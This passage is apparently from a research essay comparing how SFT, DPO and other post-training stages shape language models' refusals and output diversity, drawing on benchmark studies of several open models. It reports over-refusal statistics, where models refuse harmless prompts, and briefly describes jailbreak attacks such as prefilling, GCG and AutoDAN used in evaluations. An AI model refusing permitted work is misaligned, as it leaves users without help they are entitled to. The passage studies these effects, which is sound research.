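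*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* provides more direct evidence from the 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered 436 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate once each, and another language model labelled the final answers safe or unsafe. *How I Aligned Your Model* also trains the open base model Apertus-8B with SFT and DPO on the multilingual data. It tests on translated and localised prompts from two English collections, HarmBench and WildGuard, and on two multilingual sets, AyaRT for red-teaming and PolyTox for toxicity.

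The table gives the percentage of unsafe or toxic responses after each stage. The last column is the drop during SFT divided by the drop over the whole pipeline.

| Model and test | Base | SFT | DPO | Final RL | SFT's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OLMo 7B, ToxiGen | 81.4 | 14.4 | 1.7 | – | 84% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 39.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 103% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, AILuminate | 35.4 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 120% |
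| Olmo 3 Think, SORRY-Bench | 39.0 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 96% |
| Olmo 3 Think, AILuminate | 35.4 | 13.8 | 18.2 | 15.3 | 107% |
| Apertus-8B, HarmBench | 14.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 | – | 86% |
| Apertus-8B, WildGuard | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | – | 19% |
| Apertus-8B, AyaRT | 12.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | – | 89% |
| Apertus-8B, PolyTox | 45.9 | 14.4 | 7.1 | – | 81% |

In *Olmo 3*, three of the four shares exceed 100% because SFT alone lowered the unsafe response rate more than the full pipeline did. DPO raised the rate on both benchmarks in both routes. The final RL stage lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but neither finished model was as safe as the Instruct model after SFT.

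Some of these differences are small. The rise from 3.0% to 5.3% after DPO is about ten prompts out of 436, which could be chance if it stood alone. It is more convincing because all four comparisons show a change in the same direction, and because rates also rose under the judge model supplied with SORRY-Bench, from 14.2% to 24.9% in the Instruct route and from 34.9% to 46.3% in the Think route. The levels of harm measured by the two judges still differ widely.

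The WildGuard row for Apertus is the exception, with SFT responsible for only a fifth of the gain. There was little room for improvement, since the base model gave unsafe answers to just 3.1% of the prompts. The judge also scored the base model as refusing 44.3% of the harmless WildGuard prompts, which is odd for a model with no refusal training. Many of the model's outputs were probably useless continuations that the judge counted as safe in one test and as refusals in the other. If so, the row is weak evidence about where refusals come from.

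The multilingual study also trained models that their developers had already tuned, and SFT again produced most of the reduction in unsafe responses where the initial rate was high. In Olmo-3-7B Instruct, the unsafe response rate on HarmBench fell from 21.5% to 4.3% after further SFT and to 2.9% after DPO. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it fell from 15.9% to 1.7% after SFT, then rose to 2.0% after DPO. DPO mostly lowered the rate in this study but raised it in the *Olmo 3* pipeline. The multilingual study used its safety data for both SFT and DPO, with preference pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model itself, which may explain the better result.

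The best evidence on large commercial models comes from an informal research update by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team applied SFT with Gemini's own data mixture to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The tests covered unsafe responses to harmful prompts, over-refusal, choices in ethical dilemmas, and cheating on a programming task. The team also looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. It was surprised to find the SFT-only and production models "remarkably similar".

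This comparison is valuable because few outsiders can get a frontier model without the later training stages. However, the results appear in a chart, without numbers in the text, and the team warns against extending them to other model families or future versions of Gemini. The team credits pretraining and SFT together, so the finding doesn't show how much each contributed. The update also doesn't separate the later training into stages. DPO or another preference method could have improved safety and a later step could have undone the gain, and the models before and after the later training would still look alike.

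Preference tuning could also matter indirectly. If earlier chat models wrote some of the SFT answers, those answers would reflect habits those models had learned from their own preference tuning. Google DeepMind does not describe the SFT data in enough detail to tell whether this happened. The result supports the claim that SFT is sufficient as the last step for Gemini's safety behaviour, but it does not show that preference tuning contributed nothing to that behaviour.

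### What DPO does to a refusal

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, give a mathematical reason to expect DPO to be worse than SFT at producing refusals. Let y⁺ be a refusal and y⁻ a harmful answer to the same prompt, and treat each as a single token with its own logit s. A DPO step then moves the model in proportion to

w × ( ∇s(y⁺) − ∇s(y⁻) ), where w = σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) )

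The DPO gradient weights each pair by w. Once the refusal's logit has gained C more than the harmful answer's, w is at most about e^(−βC). DPO's push on the refusal therefore depends on how much the gap between the two logits has grown since training began, regardless of how likely the refusal is. The SFT push, 1 − p, stays strong until the refusal's probability p is high.

Suppose the model has three possible answers to the scam request: a refusal, the scam message in the preference pair, and some other scam message. Suppose also that β = 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, and that DPO raises the refusal's logit and lowers the paired scam message's logit by the same amount.

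| Change in each logit | Refusal | Scam in the pair | Other scams | DPO weight w | SFT push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.917 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.228 | 0.005 | 0.767 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

In the second row, the DPO weight has fallen to a tenth of its initial value, although the model still writes a scam 96% of the time. The model has mostly learned to avoid one particular message. SFT on the refusal would still update the model at almost full strength.

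A real model uses the same weights for all its answers, so lowering the probability of one scam message will usually lower the probability of similar ones. The example is too pessimistic in this respect. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the same update may also raise the probability of answers that appear in no pair and lower the probability of the refusal. They measured the average log-probability of refusals that followed the start of a harmful answer and found that it was lower after DPO than in the original model, which is another case of likelihood displacement, with a refusal as the chosen answer.

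Their experiments compared training methods on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B under four kinds of attack. Two of these, GCG and AutoDAN, search automatically for text that gets a harmful request past the model's refusals. The multi-turn attack leads up to the request over several exchanges. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Llama: original | Llama: SFT | Llama: DPO | Gemma: original | Gemma: SFT | Gemma: DPO |
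|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 54.7 | 7.1 | 21.0 | 34.6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| GCG | 30.7 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 19.0 | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| AutoDAN | 19.8 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Multi-turn | 52.1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 55.4 | 50.5 | 44.6 |

SFT did clearly better than DPO against prefilling on both models. Results on other attacks were mixed, with DPO slightly better against GCG on both models. The SFT data included refusals that interrupt a harmful answer, which train the model directly against prefilling, and adding such examples made DPO more robust too. I would put less weight on the overall ranking than on the prefilling result, which matches the theory's prediction.

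Zhao and colleagues' method supports the same diagnosis. It drops the comparison between the two answers, trains on the refusal with the ordinary SFT loss, and uses a separate term to make the harmful answer less likely. The training signal for the refusal therefore no longer weakens as the gap between the answers widens. On Llama, prefilling attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time after this training, compared with 7.1% after SFT alone, so the SFT term probably provides most of the protection against that attack.

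These models could already refuse many requests before the experiment. Menezes and colleagues tried DPO on models that almost never refused, and it failed three times. In the most instructive attempt, on the first generation of their model, each training pair contrasted a good refusal with a harmful answer the model had written. By the end of training, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every pair, but it refused none of 16 harmful prompts outside the training data.

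The training record helps explain how both can be true. With β = 0.1, the refusals ended with an average implicit reward of 0.85. If this figure follows the usual definition, their log-probability had risen by 8.5, which makes a typical refusal about 4,900 times as likely as before. That increase applies to the whole answer. Spread evenly over a refusal of 40 tokens, it makes each token only about 24% more likely. If the opening word of a refusal had a probability of 1%, that would rise to about 1.2%, and the model would still comply.

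This failure differs from the one in the scam example. The average gap between the implicit rewards was 1.03, which corresponds to a DPO weight of about 0.26, roughly half its initial value. The run lasted only 153 steps at a low learning rate, and a longer one might have produced some refusals. The test also used only sixteen prompts, and a model that refuses 17% of the time would refuse none of them about one time in twenty. Still, the attempt shows that a near-perfect score on preference pairs is no evidence that a model will refuse when it writes freely.

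### The advantage of going first

SFT accounts for a large share of the safety gain partly because it comes first. If two training stages each removed 85% of the remaining unsafe responses, a starting rate of 80% would fall to 12% after the first stage and 1.8% after the second. Whichever stage ran first would account for 87% of the total reduction.

The first OLMo fits this pattern closely. SFT removed 82% of the initial toxic responses, and DPO removed 88% of those that remained. Groeneveld and colleagues also list TÜLU 2, a Llama 2 model with the same post-training recipe, in which DPO cut the toxic share from 7.0% to 0.5%, a reduction of 93%. Measured this way, DPO was at least as effective as SFT, and the 84% in the earlier table reflects the order in which the methods were applied more than the methods themselves. Results for Apertus were mixed, with SFT removing the larger proportion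 on HarmBench and PolyTox, and DPO on WildGuard and AyaRT.

The order of the training stages cannot explain the results for *Olmo 3*, where DPO made the models less safe. Olmo 3 also allows a rough comparison of SFT and DPO as the second stage, because its Instruct and Think routes both pass through the Think model's SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint had an unsafe response rate of 8.9% on SORRY-Bench. Further SFT in the Instruct route lowered the rate to 3.0%, while DPO in the Think route raised it to 12.2%. On AILuminate, the rate went from 13.8% to 4.8% after more SFT and to 18.2% after DPO.

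The two steps used different data and produced different kinds of model. The Instruct model answers without writing out its reasoning first, which may make it safer regardless of the training method. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested this in another family, Qwen3, by switching off reasoning in four models without changing their weights. Their unsafe response rates fell by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. An effect of that size could explain much of the difference between 12.2% and 3.0%, so the comparison favours SFT but does not isolate its effect.

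Training without an SFT stage can also lower the unsafe response rate, as it did in some of the RL-Zero models, but their results on SORRY-Bench vary widely. The base model had an unsafe response rate of 39.0%. The rate fell to 10.3% in the version trained to follow precise instructions and rose to 55.7% in the version trained on general chat. A model can have a low unsafe response rate without refusing often.

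A cleaner test would apply DPO directly to the same base model, with the same refusals that SFT would have used. This is hard to arrange because preference tuning often relies on answers from the model being trained, and a base model asked for a bank scam will almost never produce a refusal for judges to choose. The multilingual pipeline drew its preference pairs from a model that SFT had already taught to refuse. Without that step, developers have to take refusals from elsewhere, as Menezes and colleagues did, or obtain them with a system prompt. DPO then has to raise the probability of answers that the model would hardly ever write, and the failed run by Menezes and colleagues shows that even a large relative increase can be far too small.

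## What preference tuning changes about refusal

DPO can fail badly when a model never refuses, but most developers apply it after SFT has already taught the model to refuse. DPO can still change which requests the model refuses.

Suppose a fine-tuned model refuses the bank-password scam 98% of the time, a question about how such scams work 50% of the time, and a request for a warning to an elderly relative 2% of the time. If preference tuning then subtracts 1 from the log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)), for all three prompts, the refusal rates become 95%, 27% and just under 1%. This uniform shift lowers refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and it affects the borderline request most. A model that had become better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones would refuse more of the former and fewer of the latter.

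### Refusals in Hausa and Arabic

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* proposes that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that writes poor Hausa. They machine-translated 10,000 English safety examples, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. They trained one SFT model on the corrected examples and another on all 10,000, then applied DPO to each. Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

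| Model | False refusals (%) | Helpfulness on harmless prompts (%) | Language quality on harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT on 3,000 examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

All five models refused every harmful prompt. DPO after the smaller SFT run cut false refusals from 40.5% to 11.0%, which looks like better calibration with no loss of safety, but it also returned the other scores almost exactly to their pre-SFT levels. The judge rated 94–95% of the DPO models' answers to harmful prompts as low quality, compared with 96.2% for the starting model.

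The sample answers make the 100% refusal rate doubtful. Given a prompt on how to steal candles from a shop, the starting model described the shop, and the DPO models produced confused text about it. None of them refused, but harmless text counted as safe under the judge's instructions. Given a question about a Hausa food, the starting model and both DPO models switched to Chinese.

The published refusal rate and helpfulness score for harmless prompts are also hard to reconcile. The judge labelled each answer helpful, partial or refused, and a partial answer earned half credit. A model that refused only 11.0% of the prompts would earn at least half credit on the other 89.0%, for a helpfulness score of at least 44.5%, but the reported score is 25.5%.

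The researchers attribute the poor language to DPO rewarding the difference between two answers, not fluent Hausa. That may be part of the reason, but the results look more as if DPO had undone the SFT, or had started from a model without it. The researchers used LoRA, which stores the effects of training in a small add-on to a frozen model. If the SFT add-on was missing when DPO began, training would have started from the original chat model. The paper describes DPO as continuing from SFT, and nothing in it establishes such a mistake. Still, these results are weak evidence that DPO taught the model when to refuse.

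*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* describes a much larger test, with 130 training runs on five chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers tested the models on AraSafe, a set of human-written prompts, 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful. A classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and it agreed with human judgment on 88.7% of a sample of 300 answers.

For SFT, the researchers tried several mixtures of helpful answers and refusals. For each model, they kept the run with the fewest false refusals among those that refused at least 90% of the harmful prompts. They then ran DPO on 20,000 preference pairs. Half ranked a refusal above a harmful answer on a harmful prompt, and half ranked a helpful answer above a refusal on a harmless one. The table shows results for the four models measured directly at every stage, in the order starting model, SFT, DPO.

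| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Separation, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 → 16.5 → 16.3 | 86.2 → 92.3 → 88.1 | 1.95 → 2.40 → 2.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 → 22.0 → 31.3 | 79.6 → 92.8 → 96.2 | 2.08 → 2.23 → 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 → 22.6 → 17.9 | 71.1 → 92.8 → 86.1 | 1.87 → 2.21 → 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 → 18.6 → 13.7 | 69.9 → 92.4 → 89.5 | 1.91 → 2.33 → 2.35 |

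The last column gives d′, which is not in the study but follows from its refusal rates. It is a measure from signal detection theory of how well a model separates harmless prompts from harmful ones. The calculation assumes that every prompt has some level of apparent harm, that the model refuses above a threshold, and that the levels for harmless and harmful prompts form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is d′, so moving the threshold changes both refusal rates but not d′.

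SFT raised d′ in all four models. DPO barely changed it in Llama and the larger Qwen model, and lowered it in the other two. After DPO, refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts rose in Llama and fell in the other three models. In this experiment, DPO mainly changed how readily the models refused, while SFT also made them better at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The comparison favors SFT somewhat, because the researchers chose the SFT runs by their scores on the same test prompts.

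Changing how readily a model refuses did not always help. ALLaM's refusal rate fell by 4.2 points on harmful prompts but by only 0.2 points on harmless ones. Llama became more likely to refuse harmless prompts even though it had been trained on 10,000 pairs to prefer helpful answers to refusals. However, failing to refuse did not always mean giving a harmful answer. Human annotators found 44 answers to harmful prompts in their sample that did not effectively refuse, and judged only 25 of them harmful. The others were mixed refusals, confused text or safe redirections.

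DPO can also produce very different false refusal rates from the same preference pairs, a problem that has little to do with calibration. Two Llama runs used an earlier version of the preference data, which contained two helpful answers for each harmless prompt. They ended with false refusal rates of 29.5% and 74.8%, a difference of about 4,900 prompts. The data file listed the harmless pairs first in one run and the harmful pairs first in the other, but the researchers claim no effect of order because the training software reshuffled the data by default and there was only one run of each kind. The larger Qwen model, trained with the same two arrangements, had rates of 14.8% and 14.9%.

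The Llama run with 74.8% false refusals also refused fewer harmful prompts than the other Llama run, 89.3% against 94.9%. A stricter refusal threshold would have raised both rates, so the model had instead become much worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. A single DPO run can therefore be a poor guide to what DPO usually does.

SFT also changes which prompts a model refuses. After ten training steps (320 examples) on refusals alone, both ALLaM and Llama refused almost every harmless prompt. Adding helpful examples partly corrected this. ALLaM's false refusal rate fell from 28.1% to 17.7% as the share of refusals in its SFT data fell from 30% to 5%.

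### Differences that appear only after DPO

The Arabic study does not explain why the same pairs made Llama stricter and other models more lenient. The models differ in size, architecture and previous training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* isolates one possible cause, the text used at the end of pretraining.

The researchers took an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, after 49 billion tokens of training. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. Two of the sources were web text, and the others were mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussions of norms for AI, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. The researchers then trained all six copies with the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of them refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs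 from UltraFeedback, a dataset that mainly rewards helpfulness. They repeated SFT and DPO with three random seeds.

After SFT, the copy trained on ordinary web text refused 89.5% of harmful prompts, averaged over three benchmarks, and the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2%. DPO lowered these rates by 32.2 and 24.0 percentage points, respectively. The two declines differed most on the harmful prompts of XSTest, a benchmark that tests how models distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones. On those prompts, the refusal rate fell by 51.9 points for the web-text copy and 35.7 points for the safety-text copy.

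An F statistic measures the divergence across all six copies by comparing the variation between copies with the variation between repeated runs of the same copy. It would usually be near 1 if the copies differed only by chance, but it was 3.3 after SFT and rose to 16.4 after DPO.

The copies probably differed slightly after SFT. With six copies and three runs each, an F of 3.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, just below the usual threshold for significance. The study describes the copies as statistically indistinguishable because separate comparisons between the safety-text copy and each of the other five found no significant differences, but tests with three runs per group easily miss modest differences. Even so, the initial difference can't explain the main result, because the safety-text copy started slightly behind the web-text copy and finished ahead.

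DPO can expose differences between models with the same refusal rate, because that rate measures only whether a model refuses, not how close it came to answering. Suppose one model gives a refusal a probability of 95% and another gives it 60%. Under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, both models refuse every time. If DPO then subtracts 1 from each model's log-odds of refusal, the probabilities fall to 87% and 36%. The first model still refuses, but the second now answers because it started with a smaller margin.

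Hidden margins of this kind could explain the study's results, because it used greedy decoding. The researchers did not identify the mechanism, but they ruled out one simple explanation, that DPO changed the weights of one copy much more than the other. In the run they examined, DPO changed the weights of the web-text and safety-text copies by almost the same amount.

About eight points of the web-text copy's drop in refusal rate depended on the text it was trained on before SFT. Stage attribution would assign the whole drop to DPO, because the rate fell during that stage. An audit of the checkpoints after SFT would not have predicted the eight-point difference.

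Refusals also fell when the researchers used reinforcement learning, instead of preference tuning, to train the SFT models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task about equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. Further training that does not reward refusals may be enough to reduce them, which may partly explain why unsafe responses rose after DPO in *Olmo 3*.

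DPO reduced refusal on XSTest by 34.8 points when a copy was trained on web text first and safety text last, and by 50.7 points when the order was reversed. The protection also shrank with more earlier pretraining, from 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens were about 1% of earlier pretraining to about half a point when they followed 4 trillion tokens. The experiment therefore shows that hidden differences can matter, but not that a short stretch of safety text would protect a fully pretrained model. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless prompts after DPO, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

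### How models represent refusal

Refusal rates do not show whether SFT and preference tuning produce the same kind of refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, looked for differences inside the models. They used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model.

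As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations separately over 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting vector is called the refusal direction. They compared these vectors between training methods using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

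In all three model families, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training on reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, the similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle layers after both SFT and ORPO, but after training on reasoning it strengthened gradually through the network.

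Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective shapes the geometry of refusal, beyond any effect of the data. Their comparison supports an effect of the data at least as strongly. The refusal directions from SFT with and without reasoning, which use the same loss, differed more than those from SFT and ORPO, which use different losses. ORPO's loss also includes the SFT loss, which makes their similarity less surprising. DPO's loss does not, so its refusal direction might differ more from that of SFT.

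Models with similar refusal directions can still behave differently. The table gives the unsafe response rate on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, most of them disguised harmful requests, and the false refusal rate on 250 harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and measure | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsafe responses (%) | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
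| Llama, false refusals (%) | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, unsafe responses (%) | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, false refusals (%) | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, unsafe responses (%) | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen, false refusals (%) | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

ORPO produced fewer unsafe responses than SFT in every model, and also fewer false refusals. Simply refusing more or less often would have lowered one rate and raised the other, so ORPO seems to have separated harmful from harmless prompts better. It was applied directly to base models, without a previous SFT stage, so this is some of the best evidence that a preference method can do more than adjust existing refusals.

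The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because the models trained on different data. The two SFT models learned from 16,000 general prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts drawn by matching the safety prompts to a larger dataset. This difference could explain part of ORPO's advantage, and so could the SFT term in its loss. The experiment does not show that preference pairs alone would have worked as well.

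The researchers also estimated which parts of each network most affected refusal. They replaced activations from a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. In Llama after SFT, the largest effect came from an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After ORPO, the effect was spread across several feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In Gemma, the effect was fairly even across components after both methods, while in Qwen the feed-forward layers had the largest effect in every case. How a model computes a refusal therefore depends on its architecture as well as its training.

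### Why both losses favour the first tokens

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why SFT and DPO might change refusal in similar ways. They argue that both losses act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, because a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun.

DPO pushes on the logit of each refusal token with the same strength as SFT, 1 − p, multiplied by β and the pair's weight w. It pushes on the tokens of the rejected answer in the opposite direction, using the same formula. β and w are the same for every token in a pair, so they change the size of the update but not which tokens in an answer get the strongest push. An opening word with probability 0.001 gets a push about 100 times as strong as a later word with probability 0.99.

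Lyu and colleagues show that if the next token has a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of the next-token probabilities to the model's weights is less than a constant times √(2ε). A training step therefore changes these probabilities little, so later tokens that were predictable remain so at the next step. By induction, the model's predictions for the later part of the answer stay close to the base model's, provided the steps are small enough for the length of training.

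The proof requires later tokens to be almost certain, but in practice they are not. The researchers measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the tokens of existing refusals and harmful answers for 256 harmful instructions. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. They argue that a probability of around 0.5 is already high in open-ended text, where many wordings are possible. But at 0.5, ε is also 0.5 and √(2ε) is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any reduction.

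The total push on the later tokens could even be larger than on the opening ones. Five opening tokens with a push of 0.95 each add up to 4.75, while 45 later tokens with a push of 0.5 each add up to 22.5. The opening would dominate only if the later pushes partly cancelled each other out. That is plausible, because many refusals open with the same words and then differ according to the request. The argument is a reason to expect larger changes at the start of an answer, but it doesn't prove that training ignores the rest.

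If the choice between refusing and answering depends mostly on the opening words of the response, preference tuning can change which requests a model refuses by changing a few token probabilities. This could also help explain why training on reasoning data produced a different refusal direction, since a model trained on such data discusses the request before committing to a refusal. Neither study tests this connection.

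### Installing refusal and calibrating it

In a typical pipeline, SFT may teach a model to refuse, and preference tuning may then adjust when it refuses. The losses themselves don't fix these roles. SFT can also adjust when a model refuses through the balance of its examples, and ORPO can teach a base model to refuse.

"Calibrate" is also too favorable a word for some of these results. DPO on general preference data lowered the small OLMo models' refusal rates by roughly 25 to 33 percentage points, and it made the Arabic Llama model refuse more harmless prompts. Even where a tuned model refuses the right test prompts, it may not do so on unfamiliar ones, which Janiak and colleagues used to compare several methods.

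The safety proposition can therefore hold even if preference tuning matters a great deal to users. In the Arabic Llama model, SFT accounted for 80% of the rise in refusals of harmful prompts, but DPO accounted for 45% of the rise in false refusals. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would have judged DPO fairly unimportant, even though it added about 1,000 false refusals on the 10,823 harmless prompts.

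## Evidence that preference tuning narrows what models say

The view that preference tuning narrows a model's answers came from comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older form of preference tuning that relies on a reward model. In an influential 2024 paper, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF models produced less diverse summaries than SFT models. *The Alignment Tax* notes that Zhang and colleagues later saw a diversity score fall from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO.

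These results show that models lose diversity during preference tuning, but they don't show that this loss is larger than the loss during SFT. If a model gave 100 different answers before SFT, 20 after SFT and 10 after preference tuning, preference tuning would have halved the number of answers, but SFT would have removed 80 of the 90 lost. To compare the two stages, researchers also need to measure the base model's diversity.

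### Two kinds of diversity

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper by O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, used a controlled fine-tuning setup to measure mode collapse at each step of the pipeline in a series of models. Mode collapse is a model's tendency to produce only a few of the many outputs it could give. A longer abstract on the website of EleutherAI, a research organisation, mentions the well-known complaint that ChatGPT had only a handful of jokes.

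O'Mahony and colleagues distinguish the diversity of token predictions (how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens) from the diversity of finished outputs. They report that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

A model can have higher average entropy per token than another and still produce fewer distinct ideas. Suppose two models each write 50-token descriptions of a monster. The first chooses among four equally likely creatures at one point, and every other token is certain. Its average entropy is only 0.03 nats per token, but its repeated answers contain four different monsters. The second always describes the same ghost but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at ten points. Its average entropy is 0.14 nats per token, five times as high, although only the wording of its answers varies.

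Later researchers have cited the workshop paper for different conclusions. Karouzos and colleagues list it among the works that attribute the narrowing to the reward step. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as linking both instruction tuning and reward-based tuning to mode collapse.

### Story-writing and a detour through the base model

Work on fiction most clearly supports the claim that DPO causes most of the narrowing. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Peeperkorn and colleagues found that the diversity of generated stories fell most steeply at the DPO stage.

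Peeperkorn and colleagues also tried to restore diversity without retraining. Their method, conformative decoding, steers a tuned model towards its base model's choices as it writes, but only among next tokens that the tuned model considers likely enough. Diversity among answers to the same prompt rose significantly in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, where the variety of short word sequences fell. Diversity across prompts rose in all of them. They describe the gains as modest, which makes sense, because the method can't recover an idea if the tuned model gives its first word too little probability to pass the cut-off.

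The experiment confirms that the base model has variety that the tuned model lacks. The tuned model went through both SFT and DPO, so this difference is not evidence that DPO in particular reduced variety. Steering the DPO model towards its own SFT checkpoint would better test DPO's effect.

### The Zephyr test

Zephyr's developers built the open chat model by applying SFT and then DPO to Mistral-7B, and they released the model after each stage. The DPO stage used about 60,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.1. For *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu took 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and sampled ten answers to each question from Mistral-7B and from both Zephyr checkpoints. Liu then grouped similar answers into clusters.

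Liu's main measure is the share of questions for which all ten answers fall into one cluster. This suits the paper, which tests methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from disagreement among its answers. When all ten agree, these methods have no disagreement to measure. The table also gives three other measures for the same models, with entropies in natural-log units.

| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | SFT's share of the change |
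|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a single cluster | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 38% |
| Mean number of clusters | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | 51% |
| Mean entropy over clusters | 2.170 | 2.024 | 1.897 | 53% |
| Mean entropy per token | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 | 30% |

Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause of the narrowing. The percentages in the first row represent 0, 3 and 8 questions out of 200, so the conclusion depends on five extra questions after DPO. Even if the three questions were all among the eight, the other five would all shift in the same direction by chance about one time in sixteen. The abstract gives a p-value below 0.003 beside these percentages, but it comes from tests that compare the number of clusters. By that measure, both stages reduced diversity significantly and by almost the same amount.

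The first two rows disagree because the single-cluster rate counts only questions whose answers all fall into one cluster. If a question's answers go from nine clusters to two, most of their variety is lost but the rate doesn't change, whereas a drop from two clusters to one raises it. Later training stages therefore tend to raise the rate more, because they start from a model whose answers are already closer to agreement.

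The number of clusters has a different weakness, which also makes the later stage look more responsible for the narrowing. Ten samples can't contain more than ten different answers. Suppose a base model has 1,000 equally likely answers, its SFT version has 100 and its DPO version has 20. Ten samples from each would contain an average of 9.96, 9.56 and 8.03 different answers. SFT cut the number of possible answers tenfold and DPO cut it fivefold, yet the average count falls by 0.4 after SFT and 1.5 after DPO. Mistral's base model started at 9.28 out of 10, so the test may well understate how much diversity SFT removed.

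The clusters also reflect wording more than meaning. Liu merged two answers if they shared at least 40% of their distinct pairs of adjacent characters, and also merged answers linked through a third answer. This rule sorts the ten monster sentences in the first section's table by wording, putting Model A's five descriptions of the same ghost into five clusters and Model B's five different monsters into one. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu also clustered Qwen3-14B's answers by meaning. For 322 of 790 questions, the answers formed several clusters by wording but only one by meaning. Liu didn't run this check in the Zephyr test, so that test gives little information about how many different ideas each stage removed.

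Some of the lost variety would not have helped users. When Liu asked another tuned model what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, all ten answers were that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly.

### Token entropy and a second pipeline

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that DPO narrows what the model says in this pipeline, since 70% of the fall in entropy per token came at that stage. Liu measured entropy on a single answer to each question, always taking the most likely token, and included only the ten most likely tokens at each step. This cutoff leaves out more of a base model's spread than of a DPO model's, so the share attributed to SFT is probably somewhat too low.

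The Zephyr figures don't fit well with Liu's description of DPO as preserving most of the entropy per token while the variety of whole answers collapses. From the base model to the DPO model, entropy per token fell by 34% and entropy over clusters by 13%. The limit of ten samples hides some of the decline in entropy over clusters, but the measured decline is not a collapse.

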